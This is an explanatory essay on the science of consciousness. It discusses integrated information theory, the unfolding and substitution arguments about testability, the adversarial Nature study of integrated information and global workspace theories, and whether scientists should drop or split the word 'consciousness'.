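Some philosophers think science can get past the disagreements between measures by treating experience as a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not we can recognise all its members. People once identified water as a clear, drinkable liquid with no smell. After they learned that water is H₂O, they could recognise ice as water too, although nobody can pour it. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, proposes studying experience in the same way:

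1. Start with clear cases, using four kinds of evidence: what people say, the choices they make on request (such as pressing a button), how they use what they perceive in other deliberate actions, and what they consciously remember later.
2. Look for an underlying property that explains why these signs usually occur together.
3. Use that property to judge cases in which the signs are missing or disagree, and revise how far to trust each sign.

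The history of temperature suggests that a test for consciousness could be more reliable than the reports scientists used to set it up. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch in clear cases. But a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, and we now believe the thermometer, which gives the same reading for both. We can also explain why touch is wrong here: metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does.

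If this worked for experience, it could help with blindsight. Suppose scientists found a process that explains the clear cases of seeing. If that process also occurred in GY's brain when he denied seeing anything, that would support Phillips's view, whereas if it was absent when he chose correctly, that would support Michel and Lau's. Shea and Bayne have recommended a similar approach for vegetative patients.

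Shea's main concern is whether experience can occur without access, the question behind Block's methodological puzzle. The brain may have a single mechanism that makes information available for speech, planning and memory, and that mechanism would explain all four types of evidence. If scientists find only this mechanism, then experience and access always occur together. If they find two, experience and access may occur separately, but showing that one of the two is experience would take more work.

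The strategy can tolerate a few mistakes about the starting cases, as biology recovered from the belief that whales are fish, but it would go wrong if many supposedly unconscious states were faintly conscious. It would also fail to separate experience from access if, as Chalmers holds, we could know about experience only through access. Shea sets this view aside at the start because accepting it would settle the question before any research. He also assumes physicalism, though a dualist could use the same method to find the physical process that accompanies experience.

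The clear cases might also have too much in common, like Papineau's chemical process and causal pattern, which always occur together in human pain. Or they might have too little in common. "Jade" turned out to name two different minerals, and Wilkes doubted that pains, perceptions and thoughts belong to one kind. Crick and Koch assumed instead that conscious states share a common mechanism. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether they do. When Yaron and colleagues mapped the results of all their experiments together, almost the whole brain seemed to be involved in consciousness. But the map combined results about being awake with results about seeing, and didn't separate experience from the act of reporting it, so it would look scattered even if there were a single mechanism.

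## When does a definition make a theory untestable?

Cohen and Dennett's perfect experiment raised the worry that no evidence could refute some theories of experience. Whether a theory has this problem depends partly on how its supporters define consciousness. If they define it as something that need not affect what anyone does or says, they can dismiss any report that conflicts with their theory, and nothing will count against it. If they instead define it as whatever a person can report, their theory will never conflict with anyone's reports, but only because they have ruled out a conflict in advance.

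Critics most often bring the first charge against integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Its supporters hold that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does, so a computer could do everything we do without experiencing anything.

### From axioms to a quantity

In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) start from experience and look for properties that every conceivable experience must have. Besides the fact that experience exists, they list five such properties, which they call axioms. They test an axiom by trying to imagine an exception. For example, they think that if you try to imagine a flash and a bang as two separate experiences, you will only be able to imagine one experience that contains both.

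They then turn each axiom into a postulate, a requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious. They define physical existence as the power to affect things and be affected by them. An experimenter could in principle measure this power by putting the parts of a system into different states and recording what happens next.

| Axiom | What it means for an experience | What it requires of a physical system |
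|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | The system has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | It is a whole, so you don't see the left and right of a room separately | Its causal power does not reduce to that of its separate parts |
| Exclusion | It has definite limits, so your visual field stops short of the back of your head | It consists of a definite set of units, no more and no fewer |
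| Composition | It has a structure, such as a hand lying on a book | Groups of its units have causes and effects that overlap |

We measure a system's integration by considering every way of cutting its internal connections and finding the cut that least changes what we can infer about its past and future from its present state. The information lost across that cut is the system's integrated information. A system made of two unconnected halves scores zero because separating them changes nothing. A network in which signals only travel forwards also scores zero, because its later parts do not affect its earlier ones. Many overlapping sets of nerve cells in a brain may score above zero, but under the exclusion postulate only the set with the highest score is conscious.

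Tononi and Boly next map the causes and effects of every group of units within that set, and the overlaps among them. They claim that this map accounts for every property of the experience. Adding up the integrated information in the map gives Φ (phi), which measures how much consciousness there is. A system of *n* on-or-off units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups with their own causes and effects, and *m* such groups can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 overlaps. Five units therefore allow up to 31 groups and about two billion overlaps.

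The claim has some testable consequences. In much of the back of the brain, nerve cells connect to their neighbours in a grid. Groups of cells in a grid overlap and contain one another much as regions of the visual field do, and Tononi and Boly think this is why space looks extended. If they are right, changing the connections should change how space looks even if the cells' activity stays the same. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the cells responding to them. Afterwards, two other spots that were farther apart looked closer together than before, although they presumably caused the same activity.

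The step from axioms to postulates is less secure than it looks. To defend exclusion, Tononi and Boly ask you to imagine an experience that contains more or less than it does, and point out that you would be imagining a different experience. This shows only that every experience contains exactly what it contains. But the postulate also rules out two overlapping sets of cells in your brain each having an experience. Introspection can't tell you whether that happens, since you would be aware of only one of the two experiences.

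In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The formula for Φ gives no answer for a brain, because it requires a system's next state to depend only on its present state. On the usual ways of dividing a brain into units, the next state also depends on earlier ones.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins for Φ. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, they apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and measure how varied the electrical response is. The index is high in people who are awake or dreaming, and low in dreamless sleep and dreamless anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues compare such measures to a country's economic output, which people use as a rough guide to its standard of living although no formula connects the two. They distinguish a strong version of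 the theory, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities, from a weak version, which claims only that related measures help to explain consciousness in particular experiments. The results from the perturbational complexity index fit both versions, and arguably global workspace theory too.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an argument against theories like this one. It concerns networks whose signals travel in loops. Suppose that up to three tones sound one after another, and a device has to say whether the number of tones was odd. One design uses a single unit that flips whenever it hears a tone and feeds its own state back to itself. Another uses three units in a row. Each combines one tone with the result from the unit before, and no signal ever returns to an earlier unit. The two devices give the same answer to every sequence, and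 the second is an "unfolded" version of the first. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects report or do.
2. For any network with loops, there could be a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. So no experiment that relies on outputs can tell the two apart.
4. According to integrated information theory, the network with loops can be conscious and the other cannot.
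5. So the theory is false if we trust the outputs of both networks, and beyond the reach of experiment if we don't.

According to *When philosophical nuance matters*, the argument also applies to recurrent processing theory, since both theories make consciousness depend on the brain's causal structure. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) says the basic difficulty is that there is no fixed link between the process that supposedly produces consciousness and what a system does.

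Supporters of integrated information theory accept that unfolded networks are possible. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which sets out the current version of the theory, concedes that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour that a conscious one can. Tononi and Boly reply that the evidence must come from adult humans, who can tell us about their experiences. If the theory explains when people are conscious and what their experiences are like, we can use it to judge whether babies, animals and machines are conscious. An unfolded network's claim to be in pain would then be no better evidence of pain than a recording of someone saying "ouch". This is a reasonable way to treat evidence, but it means that nothing the network did could show that the theory was wrong about it.

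Other replies stress the differences between the two kinds of network. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that unfolding a human brain could take more than astronomical resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity, and that unfolded networks tend to stop matching the originals when someone interferes with them. *Time consciousness* objects that the argument treats time as a series of separate moments. Doerig and colleagues can agree that the networks differ and still ask how an experiment could show that one of these differences matters to experience.

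### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects nearly every current theory. They describe a test of a theory in general terms. An experimenter collects a set of data, *o*, from a system. Data about the system's internal workings, such as a brain scan, give the theory's prediction, pred(*o*), which is a set of experiences that the system might be having. Other data, usually a report, give the experimenter's inference, inf(*o*), which is a single experience. The theory fails the test if inf(*o*) is not in pred(*o*). The argument, which they call the substitution argument, then goes as follows:

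1. The theory makes at least some incompatible predictions, depending on the internal data.
2. Internal data and reports are independent, so systems with very different workings could give the same report.
3. Take any system, and substitute one that gives the same report but has workings that lead to an incompatible prediction.
4. The report hasn't changed, so the inference hasn't either. Since the two predictions have no experience in common, the inference can match at most one of them.
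5. We can do this for every possible report. So either every inference that experimenters make is wrong, or the theory is already false.

The substitute could be a neural network or a general-purpose computer, and unfolding is just one way to make a substitution.

A theory avoids this problem if its predictions can't vary while the reports stay the same. But if its supporters hold that people are conscious of exactly what they can report, no experiment could show a mismatch between the theory's predictions and people's reports. Kleiner and Hoel think this applies to behaviourism and arguably to global workspace theory. The claim about global workspace theory is doubtful, because its supporters also predict particular bursts of activity in the front of the brain. Nobody can infer these from a person's reports, so a brain recording could contradict the prediction.

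*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) offers a proof that substitutions do not exist for a very broad class of functionalist theories. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) replies that such theories are trivial. Suppose we replace a program with the shortest program that computes the same function. If the theory's prediction changes, the theory is false. If the prediction never changes, it depends only on the outputs that experimenters already use to infer consciousness. Functionalists of this kind already hold that a program's inner details don't matter, so they can accept this result, but they will need an argument other than an experiment to support their view.

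Kleiner and Hoel's argument depends heavily on trusting the substitute's reports as much as the original's. They consider the reply that only human reports should count, and object that we could then learn nothing from an octopus behaving as if in pain. But we can give some weight to the octopus's behavior without giving the same weight to the reports of a machine built to copy human answers. They also suggest that experimenters might change a human brain's workings, perhaps with magnetic pulses, without changing what the person says. We would need experiments to learn whether this can be done thoroughly enough to change a theory's predictions completely, because their proof can't settle that.

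A definition makes a theory of consciousness untestable if it makes people's reports of their experiences either irrelevant or conclusive as evidence. Most scientists who study consciousness treat these reports as fallible evidence.

### The test published in *Nature*

Supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed on results that would count against their theories. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and leaders of both camps were among its authors. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

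The study included 256 people. Of these, 120 had fMRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and were easy to see. Researchers who were committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

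| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what people see? | At the back of the cortex, with nothing to gain from adding the front | At the front as well | Both held the category, such as face or object. The back also held the direction a face was pointing, but the front mostly didn't. Adding the front gave no improvement |
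| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds in a burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active, but information about direction faded. The front responded only when the picture appeared |
| Which areas work together? | Areas at the back stay in step throughout | The back and the front are briefly in step | The agreed measure supported neither. A second measure found brief links of both kinds |

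Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. They acknowledge that they may have missed such synchrony, partly because they had few electrodes in the earliest visual areas. One analysis used only 12 there, compared with 472 at the front of the brain.

The biggest problem for global workspace theory is the missing burst of brain activity when the picture disappeared. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, since the front responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other areas responded when they disappeared. People's experience clearly changed when the picture disappeared, so the workspace should have responded.

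Both camps wrote interpretations to accompany the paper. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace theorists have also published a reading of the data. Tononi and Boly say that their predictions about the back of the cortex fit other evidence, from brain injuries and electrical stimulation, but remain controversial. The two camps are still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who supports global workspace theory.

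The *Nature* study tested each theory's claims about where and when consciousness occurs in the brain, because the mathematics of Φ and the general idea of a workspace are hard to test. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of either theory could change its claims about the brain and keep its central idea.

The camps may also be explaining different things. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, think this is partly why such comparisons run into difficulty. Mudrik (2025), who helped lead the *Nature* study, thinks the theories are meant to explain the same thing, the mechanisms of conscious experience.

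Even if the camps are trying to explain different things, the test can show that a prediction about the timing or location of brain activity is wrong, since both made predictions about the same pictures. It is much less able to show which brain activity *is* the experience, because people saw all the pictures clearly and there was no unconscious case for comparison. The recordings fit three interpretations. A supporter of integrated information theory can regard lasting activity at the back of the brain as the experience itself, a workspace theorist can regard it as unconscious processing, and someone who accepts Block's distinction can say that the back provides experience and the front provides access.

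### The charge of pseudoscience

The first results were announced at a conference in New York in June 2023 and received wide press coverage. In September, 124 researchers published an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience (Bayne 2023). Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes the main passages. The signatories objected that researchers had tested only "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share, and that on some interpretations of the theory even plants may be conscious. They thought the theory should be called pseudoscience until it was testable as a whole, and said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation.

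ScienceAlert quotes Chalmers, who agreed that the theory has many problems but compared the label to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's who co-wrote the substitution argument, had often criticised the theory but felt obliged to defend it. In *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he objected to a large panel of experts deciding such questions. Nautilus cites a survey at the field's main conference in which nearly half of respondents called the theory definitely or probably promising. The survey shows that many in the field took the theory seriously, but it doesn't show that the theory could be tested.

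The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), including Dennett and Doerig, set out the critics' case. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that their theory accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms. They took the accusation as a sign of crisis in the dominant view that consciousness is a matter of computation. The New York Times (2025) quotes them as saying the letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge critically and looked for lessons for the field.

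The critics are right that nobody has tested the central claim of integrated information theory. Nobody could do so directly at present, since Φ has no defined value for a brain. But Ferrante and colleagues say that the core of global workspace theory is also hard to test directly, so the problem isn't unique to integrated information theory. Researchers have also tested more than the predictions the theory shares with others. Lasting synchrony at the back of the brain is a fairly distinctive prediction of the theory, and it failed.

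The objection about plants is weaker. Barrett and colleagues agree that the theory implies a kind of panpsychism, in which all matter belongs to some conscious patch, though nearly all these patches have next to no experience. This conclusion is strange but could be true. Kleiner and Hoel point out that a surprising prediction counts against a theory only if we have other evidence of what the system experiences. We have none for a patch of empty space, so nothing contradicts or supports the prediction.

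### Is a science of experience a category error?

Love (2026) argues in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* that no theory of experience could be scientific. He starts from Nagel's point that science leaves individual viewpoints behind, which takes it further from experience. He concludes that the hard problem is a category error, because looking for a scientific theory of experience is like looking for a scientific theory of the meaning of life. Scientists can survey what people believe about the meaning of life without discovering what it is. In his view, they can likewise study which brain processes accompany experience, or how anaesthetics remove it, without explaining experience itself.

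Love's example is a power grid, which could have a higher Φ than a human brain if its parts were suitably connected. We can't ask the power grid whether it is conscious, so we have no way to check whether its Φ reflects how conscious it is. Barrett and colleagues would say that a high Φ doesn't always mean a rich experience. On their reading, a vast grid of inactive switches would have only a bare, unchanging experience of empty space. But this doesn't answer Love, who wants to know how anyone could find out whether such a system is conscious.

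One answer is that scientists often test theories about things they can't observe directly. For example, geologists infer what the Earth's core is like from how earthquake waves travel through it. Kleiner and Hoel also accept that theories in other sciences often make predictions that nobody can check. We could similarly come to trust a theory of consciousness because it explains the clear cases, as Shea proposes.

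Experience still differs in an important way from most other things that scientists can't observe. Kleiner and Hoel compare it with temperature. A physicist can test a theory connecting temperature to the motion of molecules by measuring each independently. In consciousness research, both the scan data and the report come from the brain, and no separate instrument detects the experience. This makes it hard to discover whether reports are systematically wrong.

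But Love's conclusion doesn't follow. You know about your toothache in a way that your dentist doesn't, but your dentist can still have good evidence that you have one. Love accepts that we infer other people's experiences from their behaviour and bodies, and he calls the search for the brain processes that accompany experience legitimate science. That research depends on treating reports as evidence of experience. If reports are evidence, they can also count against a theory that predicts the wrong experience. For example, if people in the experiment with the flashing spots had reported no change in how far apart the spots looked, that would have counted against a theory that predicted a change.

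Love's argument is stronger against attempts to solve the hard problem itself, and when it is applied to things very unlike us. He thinks we have to judge whether such things are conscious by analogy, intuition and philosophical argument, which is how we know that a calculator isn't. But he adds that our intuitions should respond to what we learn about how a thing works. If scientists found out which features of the human brain matter for experience, we would know much better which analogies to trust.

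## Should science stop using the word?

The psychologist George Miller wrote in 1962, "Consciousness is a word worn smooth by a million tongues", and suggested that psychologists might ban it for a decade or two while they developed more precise terms for its several meanings. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene wrote in *Consciousness and Cautiousness* (2005) that he was glad Miller and many other leading scientists had ignored this advice.

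But most experimental psychologists were already avoiding the word. Early in the twentieth century, some laboratories had studied thought through trained introspection and disagreed about whether every thought consists of images. Each side cited its own observers, and nobody found an unbiased way to compare them. According to *Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018), this failure helped the behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only what everyone could observe. Psychologists continued to avoid the word after behaviourism declined. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology*, a 1980s history, Bernard Baars describes how they wrote "selective attention" instead of "consciousness". In the 1960s and 1970s they ran many experiments on mental images but could not write that an image is conscious.

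Research on the subject carried on under other names. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes studies from the 1950s to the 1970s of patients with amnesia, blindsight or surgically separated brain hemispheres. Patients in all three groups responded appropriately to things they denied seeing or remembering. Psychologists also adopted narrower terms. *The inevitable contrast* (2013) mentions "subliminal" in research on perception, "pre-attentive" in research on attention and "declarative" in research on memory. Each term kept the contrast between conscious and unconscious but applied it to only one kind of task. The sleep researcher Allan Hobson welcomed the return of the word "consciousness" but feared that scientists had not learned enough in the meantime to avoid the old mistakes.

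Avoiding the word also made some ideas harder to discuss. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and a colleague showed people words very briefly and found that they reported taboo words less often than neutral ones. Bruner proposed that people were defending themselves against perceiving the taboo words. Critics found this incoherent, since a mind must perceive a word before it can keep it out. Baars points out that the idea makes sense if the brain can register a word and stop it from becoming conscious, but psychologists then had no accepted way to say this. Bruner might still have been wrong, because people may have been embarrassed to say the taboo words. But psychologists could have argued about that sooner with a pair of terms such as "registered" and "perceived", the kind of vocabulary Miller wanted.

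### Denying the thing and dropping the word

Irvine and Sprevak distinguish entity eliminativism, the view that consciousness does not exist, from discourse eliminativism, the view that scientists should stop talking about it. A person can hold either view without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but thought physicists should go on talking about them, because the idea helped them remember and predict results. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted to keep inner states out of psychology, but his objection was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant".

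| | Would keep the word in science | Would drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not deny that consciousness exists | Dehaene | Skinner |
| Denies that it exists | Frankish, about phenomenal consciousness | The behaviourist John Watson, on Baars's account |

Frankish suggests that scientists could keep the word "phenomenal" by redefining it to refer to the physical properties that produce the illusion. Irvine and Sprevak think this would confuse people and isn't necessary. A psychologist who studies children's dreams can talk about Santa Claus without believing in him or giving his name a new meaning.

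Discourse eliminativists have to show that scientists would do better with a different vocabulary, since scientists rarely give up a concept just because it has faults. They don't have to show, as Anthis tries to, that consciousness is unreal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, for example, recommends replacing the word with more specific descriptions of what minds do, but does not deny that consciousness exists.

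### Irvine's argument

The best-developed case for dropping the word comes from Elizabeth Irvine's 2012 book *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept*. It takes no position on whether experience exists. Its central argument, which Irvine and Sprevak restate, runs roughly as follows:

1. Different measures of consciousness often disagree about the same person.
2. No measure is both reliable and close to what people ordinarily mean by "conscious", so researchers could settle these disagreements only by decree.
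3. Researchers who use different measures find different mechanisms in the brain.
4. These mechanisms have no more in common than any arbitrary collection of mechanisms for perceiving and thinking.
5. So the word does not pick out one thing for scientists to study, and they should replace it with narrower terms.

Measures that force people to choose between answers give stable results, but they often count people as conscious of things they firmly deny seeing. Reports are closer to what people mean by being conscious, but they depend on how the experimenter asks. For example, people say "I saw it" more often when the reward for saying so correctly is large and the penalty for saying so wrongly is small. Irvine argues that training people to report more carefully only replaces one bias with another.

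The choice of measure then affects what researchers find in the brain. A generous measure leads them to early activity in the sensory areas, and a strict one to later activity that depends on attention. If they define consciousness as whatever the strict measure detects, they will find its mechanism, but only because they decided in advance what to look for.

Irvine also objects to how researchers respond when a person has one ability but lacks another that normally accompanies it. Cognitive scientists usually take this as a reason to revise their categories. For example, amnesic patients who can learn new skills but can't remember new events helped to persuade psychologists that there is more than one kind of memory. But when a patient can identify something she denies seeing, researchers keep the categories "conscious" and "unconscious" and argue about which one applies.

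### A replacement at work

The case of SL, a stroke patient who is blind in half of her visual field, shows how the replacement would work. Researchers tested her twice with coloured discs in her blind area, first with a yes-or-no question about what she had seen and then with a graded scale. Each time, her forced choices and her own reports led to opposite conclusions about whether she was conscious of the colours.

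Under Irvine's proposal, the researchers would report that SL discriminated colours better than chance when forced to choose in the first experiment but not in the second, and that she reported seeing something far more often with the scale than with a yes-or-no question. These statements don't conflict, and each raises further questions, such as how faint the discs can be before her choices fall to chance, or which parts of her brain she needs for choosing but not for reporting.

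Much of the dispute about blindsight would remain after the change. Phillips and his critics could still ask whether a single faint signal produces both a patient's denials of seeing anything and the correct choices. But they could no longer ask whether the patient has faint visual experiences, as Phillips claims.

A vocabulary based on tests also has to leave room for things that the tests don't directly measure. Baars illustrates this with Sperling's experiment on letters. Anyone who had defined visual memory as the number of letters people can report would have concluded that it holds three or four. Sperling's results made sense only if there was a larger store that no single report could reveal. Irvine can accept this, because her terms are meant to help researchers find the mechanisms behind the results. But if scientists may infer a memory store that they can't directly measure, they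 need a further reason not to infer experience in the same way.

### Replies to Irvine

Reviewing Irvine's book, Benjamin Kozuch (2013) thinks it exposes real weaknesses in consciousness research but probably does not show that a science of consciousness is impossible. His main objection is to a separate argument in the book, about researchers who try to find the basis of experience by looking for a stage of brain processing that carries the same information as the experience. Irvine argues that they will never find one, because the brain processes the same scene in several overlapping and sometimes inconsistent ways, while researchers assume that experience is unified and consistent.

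Kozuch replies that this shows only that not all of the brain's information about a scene is conscious. Some consistent part of it might still match what the person experiences. He adds that a brain process that is the basis of an experience of red must presumably represent red, so there has to be a match somewhere. This is a good reply, but it doesn't affect the argument from conflicting measures. To find the match, researchers would first have to know what the person experiences, and for that they would have to rely on the reports that Irvine distrusts. Irvine and Sprevak's later version of the case for dropping the word uses only the measures and the mechanisms.

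When measures conflict, scientists may not have to choose one by decree, because they can sometimes improve a measure instead, as when people eventually came to trust thermometers over touch. Shea's proposal to treat experience as a natural kind relies on this. The proposal works only if the clear cases share a mechanism, which Irvine denies and Wilkes doubted because of how people use the word in everyday life. Dehaene thinks the evidence already points to a shared mechanism, since brain activity changes greatly when people lose or regain consciousness and when they become aware of a stimulus. But his interpretation of this evidence depends partly on global workspace theory, which failed one of its main tests in 2025.

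Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, accepts that scientists may find several overlapping kinds where they hoped for one, but thinks it would be too pessimistic to drop the concept. Biologists have the same problem with "species", which they define in several ways. Chin argues that biologists can legitimately decide which kind the word refers to, depending on what they are studying and within limits set by the evidence, and that different groups of consciousness researchers could do the same.

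The obvious objection is that scientists' choice of words doesn't determine whether a mouse feels anything. Chin quotes Block's warning that such decisions "need not stick". If researchers decided that "conscious" applies to fish, people would still ask whether being a fish feels like anything in the sense they had in mind before. Chin replies that such decisions need not abruptly change the subject. The comparison with species is most convincing if Papineau is right that our concept of consciousness leaves some cases open. If experience is always definitely present or absent, a decision about the word "conscious" could be mistaken in a way that a decision about "species" usually isn't.

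### Drop it, split it or revise it

| Policy | What researchers would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the word | Name the ability and the test for it | They can't say whether a person experienced anything |
| Split it | Use different words for experience, access, wakefulness and so on | They may have no test that tells two of the parts apart |
| Keep it as a provisional label | Say what they mean by it and revise the concept as they learn more | The meaning may change without readers noticing |

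One argument against dropping the word is that researchers may stop checking for what it refers to. Dehaene complains that many papers on subliminal priming, in which a hidden word affects how people respond to the next word, did not measure whether people had noticed the hidden word. In one set of experiments, the results changed greatly when the researchers separated people who had seen some of the hidden words from people who had seen none. But this is an objection to careless avoidance of the word, because researchers who follow Irvine's advice would still ask people what they saw and record the answers.

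Block's story of the Florentine experimenters, who needed separate words for heat and temperature, supports splitting "consciousness" into separate terms. But the experimenters had two tests that ranked heat sources in opposite orders. Without a comparable pair of tests for experience and access, separate words make Block's question clearer but no easier to answer.

Irvine objects that calling perceptual and cognitive abilities "subtypes of consciousness" merely gives them a second set of labels, "of little practical or explanatory benefit". This is a fair complaint about access consciousness, which we could call availability. It applies to phenomenal consciousness only if experience is one of those abilities, and Chalmers and Dennett disagree about whether it is.

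Fitch and colleagues recommend keeping the word "consciousness" while remaining ready to revise the concept. They compare the concept with "declarative" knowledge, which psychologists first identified by asking people to state what they knew. Rats and monkeys can't state anything, so researchers began to count trained responses as a kind of report. In one experiment, monkeys learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. The researchers then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People who see this say that the image switches between the face and the house, and the monkeys held and released the button in a similar way. Brain activity followed the switches in both species. Researchers have since linked declarative learning to the hippocampus and nearby areas, and the learning of skills to other circuits.

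This concept became more useful as its definition changed, though it supports splitting concepts too, because it began when psychologists divided memory into kinds. It also shows the danger of revising definitions. Once a button press counts as a report by definition, someone may conclude that monkeys have conscious experiences without noticing that the conclusion depends partly on the definition. Fitch and colleagues ask for critical standards as well as open minds, but they let contributors to their collection define consciousness as they liked, and the contributors used the word in different ways.

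### Outside the laboratory

Irvine and Sprevak limit discourse eliminativism to serious science, so it doesn't apply to how other people talk. But doctors, lawmakers and ordinary people often ask scientists questions that contain the word "consciousness" or one like it.

In medicine, replacing the word with narrower terms would clearly help. The chart entry "no response to commands at the bedside, follows commands in the scanner" is more informative than "unconscious". But new words don't guarantee clarity. *Patients with Disorders of Consciousness* (2023) says that writers confuse "unconscious", "nonconscious" and "subconscious". Narrower terms may also fail to answer the question a person is asking. Someone about to have an operation wants to know whether she will feel it. An anaesthetist could truthfully tell her that she won't move, respond or remember anything, and she could still worry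 that it will hurt.

Animal welfare law raises a similar problem. Lawmakers could protect every animal that learns to avoid places where it has been injured. Courts could apply this rule more easily than one about consciousness, and scientists could test animals for the ability. But lawmakers would choose this ability because they take it as evidence that the animal suffers, and they would need some way to say so when a new case came up. Fitch and colleagues note that fish have very few legal protections, often because people assume without good evidence that fish can't feel pain. A biologist who wants to challenge that assumption has to discuss whether fish feel pain.

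Chin's policy could also cause trouble in court. If two groups of scientists defined consciousness differently, a fish might be conscious under one definition but not the other, and a judge would have to choose between them. Biologists can live with several definitions of "species" more easily, though the same problem can arise when a law protects a species.

In moral arguments, people can often give up the word "consciousness" more easily than the idea. "If lobsters are conscious, boiling hurts them" means much the same as "if lobsters can feel anything, boiling hurts them", so banning only the word "conscious" would change very little. If the ban also covered "feel" and "hurt", scientists could still tell us that a lobster thrashes in hot water and that some of its nerve cells respond to damage, but we would have to decide whether either fact makes boiling it wrong. Many people would say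 that depends on whether the lobster feels pain. Others think pain is bad because the sufferer desperately wants it to stop. If they are right, scientists could answer the moral question by finding out whether a lobster has such a desire, without asking whether it is conscious.
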